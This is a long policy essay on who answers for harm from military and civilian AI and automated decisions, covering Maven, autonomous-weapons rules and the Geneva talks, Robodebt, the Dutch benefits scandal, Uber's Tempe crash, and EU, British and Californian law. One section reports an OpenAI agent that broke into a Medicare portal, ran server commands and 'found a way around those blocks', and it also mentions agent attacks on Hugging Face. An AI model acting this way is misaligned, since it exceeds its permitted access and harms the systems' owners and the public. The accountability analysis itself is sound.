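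Software may still have affected who is to blame at Minab. Nobody at Kunduz could say they had expected the missing list of protected sites to warn them. Some of Central Command's staff apparently did expect a warning from Maven, which gives each of them a partial excuse. If an investigator finds that expectation reasonable, perhaps because their training encouraged it, the blame moves to whoever trained them. If nobody had told them to expect a warning, they neglected an ordinary duty. The officials' phrase "overreliance on AI" could describe either situation, so it is little help in deciding who deserves blame.

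Records that would settle the question probably exist. Maven's logs could show what reviewers saw when they opened the Minab file, in particular whether the screen gave the date of the last assessment, and whether anyone looked at a recent image. Training materials and contracts would show who was supposed to check old records. Investigators could also run the February target list through Palantir's new checks. If the checks flagged the school at once, a feasible safeguard was missing on the day, and investigators would then need to find out whether anyone at Central Command had asked for it.

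A wider audit would test what the software contributed to the error. Independent analysts could draw a random sample of the first day's targets and another from a campaign that staff planned without Maven, then compare how many records in each were out of date and how many of those the reviewers had caught. If reviewers caught a much smaller share with Maven, even after allowing for the time they had, the software had probably made them less watchful. If the rates were similar, Minab would look more like Belgrade, where several people trusted an old address in a database.

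## What rules militaries have accepted and refused

The law of armed conflict applied to the Minab strike whatever software American planners used. Armed forces have accepted far fewer rules written for AI. Most of these are internal policies or political statements, which a government can change on its own, and most deal with weapons that choose their own targets. The rules usually don't cover software that recommends a target to an officer.

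### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The January 2023 version (Department of Defense, *DoDD 3000.09*) binds the whole department, including the armed services and combatant commands, and covers weapons from design to use. Because it is an internal order, it does not bind allies or the CIA, and the victims of a strike have no obvious way to enforce it.

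The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, because the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. People have to decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but they do not have to approve each target. For a gun that shoots down missiles over open sea, switching it on at the right moment may be enough. A drone searching a town for vehicles would presumably need more human judgment, but the directive sets no minimum, which makes the standard hard to breach.

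Testers must also show that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for instructions. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) adds that anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon must take appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement.

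Some weapons also need approval from senior officials:

1. Staff use a flow chart to work out whether the weapon needs a senior review. Weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected are generally exempt, and so are supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks.
2. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve any other weapon.
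3. Before troops receive it, a similar group must approve it again, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research.
4. The deputy secretary of defense can waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need".

In 2023 Breaking Defense inferred from a Pentagon statement that no weapon had yet gone through this review, either because no proposed weapon was autonomous and lethal enough to require it or because officials had waived it for those that were. Congress has since required the defense secretary to notify its defense committees within 30 days of any waiver, according to a summary in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. The notice must include the reasons, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration.

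The directive prohibits no particular weapon, a point the Pentagon stressed when it published the 2023 text, according to Breaking Defense. Many people mistake it for a ban on "killer robots". The directive also has little to do with software like Maven, because the Department of Defense wrote it for weapon systems, and a program that ranks targets at a headquarters is not obviously one. If a weapon includes such functions, the directive treats it as semi-autonomous as long as an operator still selects the targets, and semi-autonomous weapons are usually exempt from senior review. A developer can therefore avoid the strictest scrutiny by having a person approve each recommendation, even if that person has no time to check it.

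These rules may already have changed. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, required the defense secretary to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The update was due by 3 September. CSIS wants the Pentagon to treat the whole chain of software that leads to a strike as a weapon system in its own right, which would bring targeting software under the directive. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours a more modest update of the existing definitions.

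### An "AI-first" force

The Pentagon now also has a strategy that pushes in the opposite direction from the directive. In a January 2026 memo, it declared that it would become "an 'AI-first' warfighting force across all components", according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Around the start of October, Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous warfare under a four-star officer. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) describes the command's purpose as fixing a purchasing system that does not keep pace with technology.

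The strategy does not repeal the directive, and an army can in principle adopt AI quickly and test it well. On 14 October, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, provided some evidence on whether the Pentagon is doing both. It surveyed ten officials, each working on a different AI project. The projects included software that identifies targets, processes surveillance or supports tactical decisions, so the survey is one of the few public checks on decision support.

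The GAO asked ten officials about six "responsible AI" tenets from a 2021 Pentagon memo. The tenets call for central oversight, verification and real-time monitoring, among other things. Most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow them. But four of the ten officials said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Six had identified risks in using their system in operations.

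Ten officials cannot represent more than 300 AI projects, and some projects were at an early stage. The staffing figures are harder to dismiss. The office that helps teach the tenets had permission to hire ten people in 2023, but had filled only three posts by February 2026 and was unlikely to fill the rest. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets come from a memo, not a formal instruction. Project managers can therefore ignore them without breaking a rule.

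### From principles to a vote

International rules have developed mainly within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose separate protocols cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2019 its members endorsed 11 guiding principles on autonomous weapons. Under these principles, the law of armed conflict applies fully, and people remain responsible for decisions to use a weapon because accountability cannot pass to a machine. There must also be a responsible chain of human command. States should review new weapons for legality and consider the risk that terrorists will acquire them. The principles are not binding and do not specify how much a commander must know or control, which is why states that otherwise disagree could accept them.

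In 2023 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) asked a group of government experts to draft elements of an "instrument, without prejudging its nature", which could become a treaty or only a declaration. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that the Netherlands, which chaired the group, produced a "rolling text" and revised it from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil told the group, on behalf of 42 states, that the text was good enough to start negotiations. A year later more than 70 states supported using it as the basis for negotiations.

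The UN General Assembly has voted on a series of resolutions. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every member state, votes on them first.

| Vote | What the resolution sought | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, 2023 | A UN report collecting views on autonomous weapons | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| General Assembly, 2025 | Completion of the experts' text, "with a view to future negotiations" | 164 | 6 | 7 |
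| First Committee, 29 October 2026 | Negotiation of rules | 163 | 5 | 9 |

The first row comes from CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*. The second combines the vote recorded for the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) with the draft published by the United Nations, and the third comes from the Mexican newspaper Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. Support barely changed, although the requests became much more demanding. The group of countries voting no did change. In 2023 the United States neither opposed the resolution nor abstained, and India voted against it. In 2026 the United States joined Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus in voting no. China abstained both times.

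### The arguments for and against a treaty

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons begin by arguing that these weapons are unpredictable. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026), the Red Cross argues that users who cannot predict or limit a weapon's effects will struggle to obey the rules that protect civilians. It therefore wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately foresee or control, as well as those designed or used to attack people directly. It would allow the rest under restrictions. The UN human rights office adds that autonomous weapons that target people could spread to armed groups and criminals unless states ban them.

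In August 2026, the UN and Red Cross jointly called for urgent rules on autonomous weapons, warning that "we are now dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" (The Irish Times, *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, 2026). Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Brazil's ambassador, Federico Meyer, complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

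The United States made its fullest case against new law in a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks. The paper argued that automated identification and tracking can make attacks more accurate and reduce civilian deaths, so states should apply existing law instead of stigmatising the technology. Russia has said at the talks that existing law is sufficient and needs no adaptation for these weapons. Israel has also argued that existing law is adequate and that autonomy can have humanitarian advantages. Excélsior reports that in October 2026 the United States proposed a five-year process towards a non-binding instrument, while the Red Cross and campaigners wanted a binding one within a year.

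The claim about accuracy is plausible for some weapons, but it is a weak objection to the Red Cross's proposal because the proposal would still permit predictable weapons that attack radars or incoming missiles. A better objection is that compliance would be hard to verify. An inspector could not tell from a Patriot battery's hardware, for example, whether its crew will use the manual or the automatic mode in battle. Supporters can answer that states already accept rules on conduct, such as the ban on attacking civilians, even though nobody can verify compliance in advance.

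Those who say existing law is enough are right that it covers every weapon. No weapon is exempt from Article 57, for example. But the law leaves each army to decide how much uncertainty about a target is acceptable, and a treaty would set a common limit on that uncertainty.

China's position allows it to side with either camp. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls it a calculated ambiguity, because China favours a binding instrument "when conditions have matured". In its papers for the talks, China has also narrowly defined the weapons it would ban as lethal weapons that operate with no human involvement at any stage and cannot be stopped once launched. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China could sign such a ban without giving up anything it is likely to build.

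### Five days in Geneva

The convention's 128 members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 for a review conference, where they had to decide by consensus whether to start negotiations. About 100 states wanted binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, The Jerusalem Post reported. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the wording of the mandate as it changed. He writes for the advocacy group Lex International, and his account of the closed sessions relies partly on what delegates told people in the corridors. The main drafts were:

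1. Early in the week, a majority supported negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028.
2. By Thursday evening, brackets surrounded every operative part. "Consider and formulate" had become an alternative to "negotiate".
3. On Friday afternoon, the draft proposed a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing law.
4. During the night, this became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements.
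5. At about two in the morning, the draft called on states to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions".
6. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Russia reportedly refused to accept the word "negotiate" in any form. The resulting agreement gives the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference president, Julien Thöni, expects the work to clarify which weapons the law can prohibit and which it can only regulate.

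The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement" that kept a treaty possible, Anews reported, while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. The new mandate goes further than the 2023 mandate, which limited the experts to elements of an instrument and did not address its legal nature. But the same states can veto the recommendation in 2028. Even if they allow a protocol, it would bind only the states that join it.

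Løvold concludes that serious supporters of a ban will have to look elsewhere. States did this when they negotiated bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 without the largest military powers. Such a treaty could contain real prohibitions, and it might make the weapons less respectable even among states that don't join. But it would not bind the United States, Russia or Israel, which are among the states most likely to use these weapons.

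### The software that recommends

None of the Geneva drafts would have dealt directly with a system like Maven, because the talks concern only autonomous weapons. According to an article in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, states can ban or restrict a physical weapon, but software that contributes to a judgement is harder to regulate because it is spread through a process and leaves a person formally in charge.

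The Red Cross wants armies to use decision-support systems to inform human decisions about force without replacing them, but it has not asked for a ban. It wants armies to train users, give them time to question the output, and restrict the systems to tasks for which they are reliable. It has also suggested that armies may sometimes need to slow the process down, which is the proposal they are least likely to welcome, since many buy the software to go faster.

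The broadest political effort is REAIM, a series of summits on responsible military AI that the Netherlands and South Korea started. It covers every military use of AI, including decision support. The first summit, in The Hague in 2023, produced a general call to action. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, participants agreed on a "Blueprint for Action" that called for human responsibility, testing, training and human control over decisions about nuclear weapons. At the third, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed the final document, and the United States and China did not. The texts are not binding, and support for them fell as they became more specific.

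The General Assembly has also begun to address the subject. According to the United Nations, it adopted a resolution on AI in the command of nuclear weapons in 2025 by 118 votes to 9, and France, Israel and Russia were among those that voted against it. The Netherlands also introduced a text that provided for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026, according to a United Nations transcript.

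An article in War on the Rocks proposes measures that armies could adopt without a treaty. Under British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser assesses whether a strike would be lawful, and a policy adviser assesses whether it would be wise. In the article's example, a wanted commander is about to leave a compound near a cultural site. A strike would be lawful but would probably end secret ceasefire talks that took months to arrange. The article argues that no algorithm can settle that choice, so allied governments should agree now which judgements stay with people, and use a second AI system to challenge the first one's recommendations on legal, ethical and strategic grounds.

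Using a second program to check the first is more practical than asking officers to be more careful, because the second program can work as fast as the first. It would help least where both programs rely on the same faulty record. It could also give reviewers another reason to assume that somebody else has checked, as some of Central Command's staff assumed about Maven.

### Vendor, military or legislature

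The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon raised the question of who should set limits on the military's use of AI. Anthropic had supplied its model Claude for classified work on terms that excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In its January strategy, the Pentagon told officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts, and it wanted Anthropic to accept that standard.

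Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in a public statement in February, arguing that current models are too unreliable to run weapons without human oversight and that surveillance law does not yet account for what AI can do. The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in either use, that existing law and policy already covered both, and that a supplier should not choose which lawful operations an army may carry out. A company knows its model's weaknesses better than its customers do, but it is unelected and may see little of how an army uses the model on a classified network.

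The government did more than end a contract. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might exploit. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked these measures, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under a separate law while it considered the case. These early rulings concerned free speech and the government's purchasing powers. They did not establish that a vendor may limit how an army uses its model, and an army can usually find another vendor.

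OpenAI, by contrast, says its contract with the Pentagon rules out using its models to direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This limit therefore comes from the Pentagon's own rules. OpenAI says the contract refers to those rules as they stood at the time of the agreement, including the 2023 text of Directive 3000.09, so loosening the directive would not by itself expand the uses the contract permits.

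Neither company's terms would have barred the use of its model in ordinary targeting. Maven was running Claude when it helped generate and rank targets in the Iran war, according to War on the Rocks. Anthropic's exclusion for fully autonomous weapons did not cover this use because people approved the targets.

A legislature has the best claim to set lasting limits, since voters can remove its members and its laws bind both the military and its suppliers. So far Congress has mostly asked for information, as with the notices about waivers. In June 2026 Senators Coons and Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which would write into law requirements for reviewing and verifying autonomous weapons and "artificial intelligence capabilities". The second category could include decision-support software, which the directive largely doesn't cover. The bill would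 also make it policy to maximise the use of autonomy and AI.

In a November 2026 War on the Rocks article, Theo Lipsky connects this to the much older problem of keeping armies loyal to the state's purposes. He argues that a state now has to align both its army and its AI with itself. A model that obeys every order from the army helps the state only as long as the army is itself obedient and lawful. Soldiers have a duty to refuse manifestly unlawful orders, and a commander who replaces them with compliant software removes that check. But if the model refuses orders according to its maker's values, a private company stands between the state and its army. Laws that specify in advance what the software must refuse would avoid both problems, provided the legislature can keep them up to date.

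### One strike under each rule

In the hypothetical strike on the drilling truck, a major relied on software that the army had tested only on the coast. The case shows how much difference these rules would make.

| Rule or proposal | Does it cover this strike? | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 text | It covers the missile, but hardly the software | None, because the major exercised judgement |
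| CSIS's wider definition of a weapon system | Yes | Tests of the software in realistic conditions, possibly including inland terrain |
| The Red Cross's two prohibitions | No, because a person chose the target | None |
| REAIM's principles | Yes, if the government endorsed them | Better testing and training, if the army chose to provide them |
| The Coons–Reed bill | Probably | A review before use, which would help if it covered the move inland |
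| Anthropic's two exclusions | No | None |
| A second AI system, as in War on the Rocks | Yes | A warning that drilling crews work nearby, if it had that information |

The measures that diplomats and companies fought over hardest in 2026 would have made no difference to the four workers. The most useful measures would have forced the colonel to have the software retested before moving it, or given the major a reason to doubt it while she still had time. A single sentence in the bill or the revised directive could require a new test whenever a unit uses targeting software in terrain where nobody has tried it. The colonel would then need either a test result or a signed waiver, and investigators could ask him for it after the strike.

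## Civilian decisions: who has answered and what the law requires

Civilian bodies face courts, tribunals and parliamentary inquiries far more often than armies do. Their mistakes are therefore better documented than the Minab strike, and the people they harm have more ways to get an answer. That answer has often come late, and from people who could not have prevented the harm.

### Robodebt

From 2015 to November 2019, an Australian scheme known as Robodebt demanded money back from people who had received welfare benefits. The Department of Human Services designed it to recover overpayments going back to 2010–11, and it relied heavily on "income averaging", according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). Software compared the income people had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the two did not match, the scheme could use simple arithmetic, not AI,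 to spread the annual figure evenly over the year and treat the result as what the person had earned.

Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. Her tax record shows A$13,000, an average of A$500 a fortnight. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$150 a fortnight, the software will calculate an overpayment of A$175 a fortnight, or A$2,275 in total, even though she reported everything correctly and owes nothing.

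The system sent unlawful debt notices totalling more than A$1.7 billion without human oversight, according to The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’*. People who disagreed had to prove their earnings, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people.

Officials had reason to know that the method was unlawful. Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout* reports that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at the department, intentionally misled colleagues in another department who were preparing a 2015 Cabinet submission. Robodebt is therefore a poor example of a responsibility gap, because particular people knew about the problem and could have spoken up. It better fits Filler's view that institutions create such failures by choice or neglect.

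In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that it had no valid basis for a debt it had raised against Deanna Amato, one of the recipients. A settlement the next year was worth about A$1.2 billion, mostly in refunds and cancelled debts. Compensation was A$112 million including legal costs, or less than A$300 for each of the 381,000 people. In 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

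Individual officials took longer to answer for the scheme. A royal commission, a public inquiry that can summon witnesses, reported in July 2023. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in barnoldlaw, *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023) and referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). In March 2026 the NACC announced that two of them, including Withnell, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct (NACC, 2026). It cleared the other four, including the former prime minister Scott Morrison, and referred nobody for criminal charges. The benefits agency had taken A$11,500 from Felicity de Somerville's bank account without warning, and she called the NACC's decision "grossly disappointing" (Michael West Media, *‘Grossly disappointing’*, 2026).

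### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, software singled out families, and people then did most of the damage. From 2013 the tax administration used a self-learning model to score applications for childcare benefits by their risk of error or fraud, and officials checked those with the highest scores. One of the model's risk factors was whether the applicant was a Dutch national. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the officials were not told why an application had scored highly.

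Once an official found a fault, the office often reclaimed a whole year's benefit, even if the parent had only left out a document or failed to pay a small part of the childcare costs. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros. The office also refused many of them a reasonable repayment plan because it had labelled them fraudsters. The highest administrative court upheld this all-or-nothing approach until 2019, so appealing did little to help most parents. Tens of thousands of families suffered, and many lost jobs, homes or marriages.

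*Unprecedented Injustice*, the report of a parliamentary inquiry published in December 2020, blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts, an unusually clear example of the problem of many hands. The government resigned in January 2021, but its prime minister, Mark Rutte, won the election two months later and stayed in office. Prosecutors declined to bring charges against the tax administration. The data protection authority later fined it €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data, but the fine only moved money within the state. Parents whom the state recognised as victims could receive at least €30,000 each.

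The resignation was a real political consequence, which is rare in cases of harm from joint decisions. But the whole cabinet resigned together, two months before a scheduled parliamentary election. The resignation did not require any particular official to explain why a parent had lost everything over a missing document.

### The test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash from the car's data in its 2019 report:

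- The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her by turns as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded her previous path each time it changed its classification. It could not allow for a pedestrian crossing away from a marked crossing.
- The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, but Uber had programmed it to wait for one second before reacting, to avoid braking hard for false alarms.
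- The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to act on it.

Vasquez had been watching a television programme on her phone and looked up about a second before the crash. The board named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and failure to guard against their complacency. Uber kept the car's factory-fitted emergency braking switched off while its own system was driving, and had recently stopped putting a second person in each car.

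In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had already settled with some of Herzberg's relatives. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation.

The case only partly fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone, because Vasquez could have watched the road and probably stopped the car. But boredom and misplaced trust are predictable in someone who supervises a machine that rarely needs help, and Uber was in a much better position to prevent them. The criminal law punished Vasquez but not Uber, which had designed her job.

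### A break-in that nobody ordered

In the other three cases, a person chose the act or was supposed to supervise it. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a Medicare website, though no one had decided that it should. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by itself over many steps. This one was assigned to research public spending on medicine. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which reconstructs events from documents tabled in parliament.

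After failing to get non-public data from a health institute, the agent turned to a portal where Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, publishes statistics. OpenAI later explained that the agent had found a way to run commands on the server through its public interface without a password. It read parts of program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying that the site had blocked the agent and it "found a way around those blocks".

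OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed a public tip-off inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff noticed the email the next day and confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard on 19 September. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the response "was not good enough". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules* reports that both companies acknowledged to the inquiry that they could choose whether to report such incidents.

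Himmelreich's distinction applies here. Someone at OpenAI decided to give a model with fewer safeguards an open-ended task and internet access, although nobody there controlled whether the agent would attack this particular portal. The company can answer for taking that risk. How much blame it deserves depends on what it knew in June, a few weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face and made the danger obvious. The delay is easier to judge, because by August people knew what had happened and chose to wait.

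So far the company has apologised and sent an executive to face questions. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the Australian Federal Police told the inquiry they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The article also states that the agent broke no current law, but no court has ruled on that. A prosecutor would face the familiar difficulty that Australia's main offence of unauthorised access to data requires a person who intends the access and knows it is unauthorised.

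In November the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review that it has not published in full. One is that departments consider a "failure to prevent" offence. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a company would commit this offence if a model it had developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Unlike command responsibility, the offence would not require a crime by a human subordinate.

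The proposed offence, as described, applies to the company, which cannot go to prison, so a conviction would probably lead to another fine. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, argues that AI companies are too rich for fines to deter them and that the people in charge should be criminally liable, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that the government also plans a regulator and mandatory incident reports, in legislation due in parliament in 2027. Mandatory reports would probably have done more than a new crime to shorten the three months of silence, at least once OpenAI had found the breach.

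### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

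Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If an employee clicks "approve" on every recommendation, a company can argue that a human made the decision and that the article does not apply. The EU's Court of Justice limited that argument in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but the agency withheld the details as a trade secret.

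SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. It was worried that otherwise neither organisation would answer for the decision, because the lender that formally decides cannot explain the score, and the agency that can explain it denies making a decision.

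The judgment addresses who really decides, so it could help the claimant whose payroll record belonged to a stranger. If caseworkers accept nearly every cut the software proposes, a court might treat the proposal as the decision. Override rates and review times would then be relevant evidence. But the judgment concerned a private contract, and it doesn't settle how strongly someone must rely on a score for the score to count as the decision. It might not have helped the Dutch parents, because the model only selected families for a check, and officials then applied a harsh rule of their own.

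In February 2025, in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the same court held that another part of the GDPR lets a person demand an understandable description of how a company used their data to reach a result. Handing over a complicated formula is not enough. If the company claims a trade secret, a court or regulator can look at the material and weigh the company's interest against the person's. People in OQ's position should therefore be able to learn more than OQ did.

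### What the AI Act asks of an overseer

The EU's AI Act of 2024 takes a different approach and regulates the design of systems that it classes as high-risk. These include software for assessing eligibility for public benefits, checking creditworthiness, and hiring or dismissing workers. Article 14 requires that people can oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, the overseer must be able to:

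- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong;
- remain aware of "automation bias", a term the Act itself uses;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- stop the system safely.

For some systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

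Article 14 is unusual among laws in mentioning automation bias, but people can be aware of a bias and still not resist it. The article does not set a minimum review time or require anyone to measure how many errors the overseer catches. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. That addresses the caseworker's problem more directly, since she could show that she had no authority to open the payroll record.

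These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them to December 2027 for systems such as benefits software and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so its human oversight standard will apply to software that ranks job applicants but not to software that ranks targets for a European army.

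### Britain and California

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU and relaxed it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new rules, an organisation can automate most significant decisions without qualifying for one of the old exceptions. It must tell people about the decision, let them make representations, provide human intervention if they ask, and let them contest the result. The tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

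Supporters can reasonably say that the most useful protection has survived, because a person can still have a human review the decision. But she has to ask for the review, often after the decision has taken effect. Robodebt shows how this can harm people who are poor, ill or unused to arguing with officials. The Act is clearer than the GDPR on one point, since it defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement". Approving a decision by reflex should not count as meaningful involvement, though ministers can make regulations about what does.

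Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed a plaintiff cannot argue as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If the agent in the Medicare case had leaked patients' records and the patients had sued under Californian law, OpenAI could not have defended itself by saying that the agent had acted alone.

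The defendant could still have argued that it took reasonable care, that nobody could have foreseen the leak, or that somebody else was at fault. AB 316 stops a company from blaming its software as if it were a separate party, but it keeps those other defences. Unlike under strict liability, victims can still lose if everyone involved was careful.

In September 2026 California also adopted a law on employers who fire workers by AI alone. A year earlier Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a bill, SB 7, that would have barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss people. Any such rule faces the problem that SCHUFA raised, because a manager who signs 50 dismissals in an afternoon makes the process less than fully automatic but does little for the workers. SB 7 tried to address this by requiring a human reviewer to gather other evidence, such as colleagues' evaluations,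 when an employer relied primarily on the software.

### Ben Green's case against human oversight

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology and public policy, thinks that laws of this sort have started from the wrong place. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted decisions made by software alone, while others required that officials could overrule the software or that their involvement was meaningful. His argument runs as follows:

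1. These policies assume that people can spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes.
2. Most of the evidence, including research on automation bias, suggests that they cannot do so reliably.
3. The policies therefore fail to protect people from bad algorithms.
4. They also make such algorithms look acceptable, because an agency can answer any criticism by pointing to the official who has the last word.
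5. When something goes wrong, the blame moves from those who chose the algorithm to the official who failed to correct it.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a secret commercial score of a defendant's risk of reoffending. The court required a written warning about the score's limits and did not let the score determine the sentence. If judges can't correct for those limits, their discretion is a weak safeguard and has also helped to legitimise a tool that might not have been acceptable by itself.

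Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show, under Green's proposal, that it is suitable for the decision and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public, or a body accountable to it, would then review that case and could refuse permission. For example, a benefits office would have to test whether caseworkers catch false payroll matches before it could claim their review as a safeguard. If they caught only four errors in 100, the office would have to find a better safeguard or do without the software.

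Defenders of individual review reply that people who approve a system in advance cannot foresee every case. In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), the American legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban defend a person's right to challenge an automated decision. A matching program might be accurate enough to pass any public test and still confuse one claimant with a stranger. She needs someone who can look at her file, and she has a claim to be heard even if the error rate is low. Individual challenges can also reveal faults that the institution missed.

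Robodebt supports both sides, because individual review found the central flaw quickly but could correct only one debt at a time. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that income averaging could not by itself prove a debt. The department did not appeal, and it kept using the method for more than two years. The tribunal did not publish such rulings, so other recipients could not rely on them.

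Robodebt also raises a problem for Green's remedy. Officials did have to justify the scheme to Cabinet, but a senior manager misled the people preparing the submission. An internal justification depends on the honesty of the people who produce it. The public review Green demands would help, since outside lawyers could have spotted the missing legal advice, but agencies don't have a good record on disclosure. A review by Australia's information commissioner in October 2025 found that only four of 23 agencies with the legal power to automate decisions disclosed doing so, according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*.

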